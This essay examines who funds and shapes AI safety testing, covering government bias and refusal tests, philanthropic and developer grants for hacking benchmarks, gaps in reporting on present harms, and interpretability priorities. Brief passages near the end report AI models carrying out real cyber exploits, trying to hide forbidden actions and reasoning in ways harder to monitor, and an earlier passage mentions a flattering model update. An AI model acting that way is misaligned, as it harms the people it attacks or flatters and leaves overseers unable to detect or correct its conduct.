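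Suppliers may also have influenced the government. Vought's guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test, and it came out a month after Anthropic published a method that does this. He doesn't name a source, and other researchers had used paired questions before. Still, a government that lets suppliers choose the test may end up adopting one that a supplier designed.

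### China's tests are a legal condition

China's government can influence a model's political answers even when it isn't a customer. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must first assess its safety and register it with the authorities if it could influence public opinion. The national standard for these assessments, in force since November 2025, has numerical thresholds that the American guidance lacks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include undermining state power or "core socialist values". When the model is tested on a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

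The model must also pass two refusal tests. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the second test, a developer could pass the first with a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all.

Chinese developers must pass these tests to operate legally, and no money changes hands. A developer that fails loses the whole domestic public market, whereas an American developer that ignores the neutrality order loses only federal sales. The Chinese rules therefore show what direct regulation can do, and should not count as evidence of a funder's influence.

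### Can a small customer influence a model that everyone uses?

The defence contracts were small for these companies. Anthropic reported revenue of $14 billion a year when it announced new investment in February 2026, and its contract could account for at most $100 million of that, or about 0.7%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion by the end of 2025, so its contract could account for no more than 0.5%. By December 2026, $100 million was about 3% of OpenAI's annualised revenue from adverts alone. These percentages understate the government's importance as a customer, because agencies also buy models through resellers and contractors, and no public total includes all of those sales.

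The government's power over Anthropic came mostly from its ability to frighten away other customers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate high, but the figure is plausible. If the ban on dealing with military contractors had cost it a tenth of its revenue, the loss would have been $1.4 billion a year, or 14 times the most it could earn from the defence contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

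Yet a customer has less power over a supplier whose product it can't easily replace. Anthropic did not give in, and the government still wanted its products. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, which is good at hacking, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it.

The clearest changes have been to usage terms. Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and OpenAI agreed to allow all lawful uses. Changing these terms doesn't require training a model, and a company can give one customer different terms without affecting other customers.

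Agencies have also obtained versions that behave differently from the public ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Public health staff have good reason to ask about dangerous germs, but a safeguard may not be able to distinguish them from terrorists. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for its work. Government versions like Claude Gov let a developer meet such needs while keeping stricter safeguards for the public, so they may protect the general model from a government's demands.

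Neither the dispute nor the contracts provide evidence that Anthropic retrained its general model for the defence department. The neutrality order is more likely to have led developers to retrain their general models, because it covers ordinary chatbots bought for office work, and keeping a separate model for federal staff would be expensive. But a developer might only need to change the hidden instructions for government accounts.

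Researchers could test whether the order had an effect by running the same paired questions on models released before and after July 2025. If it did, models from companies that sell to US agencies should have become more even-handed than models from companies that don't, and the change should appear in their public versions as well as their government ones.

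## Who pays for safety testing, and which dangers get tested?

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and publishes some of the results in the system card. Developers pay for much of this testing, and philanthropies and governments pay for some. Most of the hazards these outside funders have named are rare but very severe. It is harder to find out how well anyone tests for harms that already affect ordinary users, such as bias or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

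### What the funders asked for

The main philanthropy in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made the grants described here. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of what AI agents could do in the real world. It wanted early warning of agents that could:

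- outperform people in professions that employ a large share of the workforce
- cause destruction on a large scale, such as killing thousands of people or stealing billions of dollars
- greatly speed up research, especially research on AI itself

Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million by the time it closed the call for proposals in July 2024. The call excluded tests of a model's fairness, ethics or values. It also excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how competent an agent was when it cooperated. The exclusions therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy considered fairness unimportant.

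Coefficient Giving's budgets show its priorities more clearly. It records that a companion call for research on the wider effects of language models closed after $2 million in grants, less than a tenth as much as the call it accompanied. Some of the difference may come from the cost of the computing power needed to run agents on long tasks, or from the number of good proposals.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the agent call, is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began. Open Philanthropy gave METR's tasks as an example of what it would fund, and disclosed the marriage in a footnote.

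Another call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, followed in 2025 with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It asks for tests that are relevant to catastrophic risks and hard enough to take world-class experts several days. It also offers money to improve access for outside testers, on the grounds that "we can't trust AI companies to verify their own claims".

Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, published in July 2024, offers funding to outside testers and sets out three groups of priorities. The first covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, models that operate autonomously, other threats to national security, manipulation, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The second covers advanced science, refusals, tests in more languages, and effects on society, including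 dependence and attachment as well as bias, discrimination and economic impacts. The third is tools for building tests.

Anthropic described all three groups as its highest priorities, but they had different consequences. The first measured the levels in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which determine how much protection a model needs. Anthropic could have to add safeguards if a model did well on a weapons test, but the call included no such requirement if users were found to be becoming dependent.

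Anthropic also advised applicants that a high score on a safety test should persuade experts that a major incident is possible. That standard is sensible for a test about nerve gas but a bad fit for one about emotional dependence, because a chatbot could make a million people slightly lonelier without causing anything resembling an incident.

| Call | Money | Main hazards | Harms to present users |
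|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks, 2023–24 | $25 million in total | Job replacement, mass destruction, faster AI research | Fairness and values ineligible |
| Open Philanthropy, real-world effects, closed 2024 | $2 million in total | None specified | Eligible |
| Open Philanthropy, capability tests, 2025 | $200,000 to $5 million per grant | Catastrophic risks | Not a priority |
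| Anthropic, outside evaluations, 2024 | Varied by project | Weapons, hacking, autonomy, manipulation, misalignment | In the second group |

Two government institutes also test frontier models: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Both were called "AI Safety Institutes" until 2025. The European Union buys some evaluation work through public tenders. The reports UK AISI has produced with developers give some indication of what it looks for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) left them out, along with those METR and Apollo Research had produced with developers, because they concentrated on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

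### From a grant to a system card

At least four of the agent grants paid for tests of hacking. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to a Stanford team led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, $2.1 million to New York University, $1.7 million to the University of Maryland, and $400,000 to Straumli. Together, these grants account for more than a quarter of the $25 million.

The Stanford money very probably helped to pay for Cybench, a benchmark that Liang's group published in August 2024. The grant record doesn't name it, but Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy in *Cybench* for funding the work. The benchmark has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which require a contestant to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from four existing competitions for human hackers, adapted them for AI agents, and divided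 them into smaller steps to show how far an agent got.

*SafeBench competition background art*, a copy of a page about a prize for safety benchmarks, lists Anthropic and the British and American institutes as users of Cybench. A philanthropy had thus paid for a test that a developer and two governments used. Anthropic's scores then rose quickly. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports these results:

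| Model | Share of Cybench tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

Mythos Preview attempted only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons. About 20 months after Cybench came out, Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer very informative about its best models. Some of the success could come from memorization, since the competitions had published detailed solutions. In its 2024 call, Anthropic had criticized tests of this kind and asked for new challenges without public answers.

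In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and says that METR's outside testing agreed with one of its own assessments. Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to measure hacking skill but also provided evidence about loss of control.

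Two days after publishing its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a note crediting the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, with contributing to VCT, a test of practical knowledge about viruses. Without this correction, readers would not have known that the Center was involved.

Some of Open Philanthropy's other grants had less to do with destruction. It gave Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for tests based on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. A Stanford project received $880,000 to find out whether agents could think of good research ideas. According to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, Arvind Narayanan received $863,143 to test agents on AI research. He is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so the foundation did not fund only people who shared its fears.

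Such tests are useful both to developers who want to sell agents and to people who fear those agents. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits were greater. Economists can use an accountancy test to anticipate job losses, and a developer can use it to choose which tasks to train on next.

### What developers report

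Reuel and colleagues studied 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject if it included no evaluation and 3 if it described one in enough detail for readers to understand it.

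Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, but that comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject, so they included only studies that had evaluated something relevant, whereas they included developers' reports even if those contained no evaluations. If outsiders had studied bias thoroughly in one model out of 100 and nobody had checked the other 99, the outsiders' average for bias would still be 3.

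The differences among developers are more reliable, because all of them faced the same standard:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Labour | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
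| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

Anthropic, whose call for proposals listed many hazards, did worse here than Google, Meta or OpenAI. Only 8% of all the developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

Reporting on environmental impact fell steeply, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Developers had shown that they could report it, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the decline. Reuel and colleagues say that reporting on bias also declined, but their figures are less clear on this, because the average for bias rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023.

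They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company's representative said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics "or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias, in the current political climate, is "something we downplay". The interviews took place in September 2025, two months after President Trump's order against "woke AI", though the interviewee did not mention the order. Another interviewee thought companies paid attention to toxic language because it could damage their reputation. This fits the scores, which show that developers covered sensitive content most consistently.

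Ten interviews can suggest motives but can't show how common they are. The scores measure whether a developer reported an evaluation, not how good it was, and developers may run tests they never publish. More importantly, because the study leaves out biosecurity and similar subjects, it can't show whether developers test for weapons risks more thoroughly than for bias.

Several universities, governments and foundations funded the researchers. One adviser also had support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and some of the researchers worked at Hugging Face and EleutherAI, whose models were in the study. Their models averaged 0.43 and 0.61, which gives no sign of favouritism.

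### What researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. In a separate keyword search, they found that 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

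These are percentages of all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Safety and reliability research of all kinds made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so 4% and 6% are not as small as they first appear. The gap between companies and universities was much wider on some subjects. After dividing credit for papers with several authors, Strauss and colleagues counted 53 university papers on misinformation and eight from companies.

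They found six company papers and 16 university papers about AI's influence on behaviour, and none about addiction or relationships with chatbots. But they searched for this category using words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so they could have missed a paper on emotional attachment that used none of these words. They also excluded system cards, where developers report many of their product tests. The count therefore shows that companies published little about these problems, but they may still have tested for them.

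The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study. Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project, and they mainly recommend that companies disclose more. They want companies to give academics small samples of records showing how people use their models, and to give auditors fuller access. Regulators would have the power to demand the rest. The proposal follows from the evidence, but a project focused on disclosure would also be expected to recommend it.

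Benchmarks have a different weakness. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Toxic answers to fixed prompts |
| Expected but not well understood | 33 | New ways around a model's safeguards |
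| Understood elsewhere but overlooked in safety tests | 5 | Failure on unfamiliar kinds of data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Harmful behaviour that emerges among several agents |

The finding that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only predefined risks comes from the first row. A risk is "known" if researchers have documented it, and many of the 170 tests are about bias and toxic language, which affect people now. The finding therefore does not show that benchmarks neglect either present harms or catastrophes.

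Yu and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and Cornell University, stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, so their percentages are approximate, as they acknowledge. Their search terms included "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" but not "weapons" or "hacking", which probably affected the mix of benchmarks they found. None of the three studies compares tests by who paid for them, so they can't show that funders caused the gaps.

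### Should funders concentrate on the worst dangers?

People who give priority to weapons, hacking and loss of control can start from a formula that safety engineers have long used, and that Yu and colleagues want benchmark makers to adopt:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will use AI to start an epidemic that kills a million people. A testing programme that leads developers to remove a tenth of that risk saves 1,000 lives on average. Another programme costs the same and leads to changes in chatbots that prevent 200 suicides. The first is five times as valuable. But nobody can measure the chance of the epidemic, and if it is really 0.1%, the first programme saves only 100 lives on average and the second is twice as valuable.

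OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but nobody can withdraw a virus that has spread or a model that people have already downloaded. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese group with contributors from several other countries, recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release where the consequences would be hard to reverse. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, it prioritizes a prompt response. This division is reasonable, though harms in the second group can also be irreversible, as suicide is.

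Funders can also argue that nobody else would pay. In 2023 Open Philanthropy wrote that almost no benchmarks measured progress towards the extreme abilities it feared, while companies already had a commercial reason to check for offensive language. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic and two governments pay for tests of AI models' weapons and hacking abilities. It may even support testing for some present harms. A company that earns money when people keep returning has little reason to check whether they are becoming dependent on its product, so a philanthropy that wants to fund neglected work might start there.

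Strauss and colleagues object that companies study speculative dangers while lawsuits reveal real ones. They blame commercial incentives and also a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. Present harms do have one big advantage for researchers, which is that their frequency can be estimated. Yu and colleagues show why this matters with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. They multiply the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse by how often such requests appear in a collection of real conversations:

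expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

| Content | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected frequency per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or toxic | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Sexual | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model failed to refuse sexual requests about four times as often as hateful ones, but users would receive sexual content more than 160 times as often as hateful content. (The refusal rate for sexual content comes from the paper's full results, because its summary table swaps the figures for sexual and violent content.) These figures don't measure severity, and many adults would not consider the sexual content harmful. They do give a funder the frequency half of the risk formula, and nobody has even that much for an engineered epidemic.

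A lack of evidence about a catastrophe is a poor reason to stop testing for it. The World Internet Conference says the conditions that might trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood, and testing is one way to learn about them. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, however, argued that no useful decision could follow from tests like Cybench, and called developers' safety policies "safety-washing". Open Philanthropy's representative replied that such tests were imperfect but provided some evidence for governance, and that developers' voluntary policies should not decide such matters in the long run.

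Hacking no longer fits neatly on either side of the argument over present and future dangers. The World Internet Conference counts criminal misuse and threats to critical systems among the most pressing present dangers. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other systems have carried out "cyber exploits directed at real people and systems". Open Philanthropy had paid for tests of hacking before most people saw it as an urgent problem. This supports testing for dangers early, but it doesn't prove that the more extreme ones will arrive too.

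### Did tests for emotional dependence come before the lawsuits?

A few researchers and one developer had identified the problem before the lawsuits, but most of the testing seems to have come later. Anthropic's July 2024 call for proposals listed dependence, attachment and "psychological influence". It did not mention delusions, though "psychological influence" could include them. Listing a hazard in the call doesn't mean that anyone received money to test for it. Anthropic's researchers had also published work on sycophancy by then.

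In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters. Strauss and colleagues describe early lawsuits alleging that the company's bots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The researchers searched papers up to March 2025 but found nothing about addiction or relationships. OpenAI promised routine tests for sycophancy only after its GPT-4o update in April 2025. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI that August.

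This order of events fits the view that lawsuits prompted companies to test, but the GPT-4o episode and the growing number of young users would have given OpenAI strong reasons to test even if nobody had sued. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.4 million young Americans have asked generative AI for mental health advice. Determining what the lawsuits changed would require the companies' internal records of when and why they proposed each test.

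Yu and colleagues built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. Some of the simulated teenagers state their problem directly, while others hint at it, put it in a story or reveal it over several messages. A language model grades the answers on five skills from a scale for therapists, such as showing empathy and encouraging change. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled answers, and most disagreements arose when the expert noticed something the teenager had only implied.

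They then combined the scores with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how common each problem is. For suicide attempts that caused an injury, they obtained these results:

| Model | Estimated share of teenage users | Answers below "good" | Relative burden of potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 1 |

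GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave poor answers equally often, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked them equally. But the estimated burden is 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because many more teenagers use it. The burden estimates are rough illustrations based on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for help, not counts of actual injuries.

The test also doesn't measure dependence or delusion. A chatbot could give a perfect answer to a teenager in crisis and still become that teenager's only friend. Dependence develops over weeks, but 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use a single exchange. Delusions may also grow gradually, as a chatbot agrees with one slightly odd idea after another. To test for either, researchers would have to simulate very long conversations or follow real users over time.

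Unlike most outsiders, developers have the records to follow real users. Anthropic has a team that studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 people took part in one of its studies, and that the company has released data to outside researchers. This investment in studying present harms weakens the claim that developers care only about catastrophes. But the company that pays for the team also sells the product and decides which data to release.

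A government institute or a philanthropy could pay for a more independent study. Researchers could recruit several thousand new chatbot users, randomly give half of them a version that encourages breaks and contact with friends, and compare the two groups' loneliness and sleep after six months. The developer would have to agree to supply that version, and might lose some of its most frequent users as a result.

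### Eighteen months

Developers also decide how long safety researchers can wait for results. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to explain models completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science.

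Lindsey gives practical reasons. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It also needs to investigate incidents in which models have broken into systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, which often means working out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

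With this decision, the company may have been steering its researchers towards work that helps its products. Better monitoring makes a model easier to sell, while a full theory of neural networks might not pay off for many years. But Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explain that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific problems and measuring their progress. The difficulty of the original goal is a likely explanation for two competing teams making the same choice. But both teams work for companies that sell AI, so they may also have felt the same commercial pressure.

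"Present-day safety" has a narrow meaning here. Lindsey's examples are hidden reasoning, hacking and deception by models, not loneliness or bias. The team has moved from distant research to urgent research, but it still focuses on severe dangers. The same tools might eventually help with everyday harms, for instance by detecting when a model agrees with a user against its own assessment of the facts.

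If monitoring models is as urgent as Lindsey suggests, the team's choice is sensible, but it leaves fewer people working on a complete explanation. University researchers could continue that work on models with downloadable weights, which are usually some months behind the best models. They would need a funder willing to wait much longer than 18 months, as CIFAR was with neural networks.
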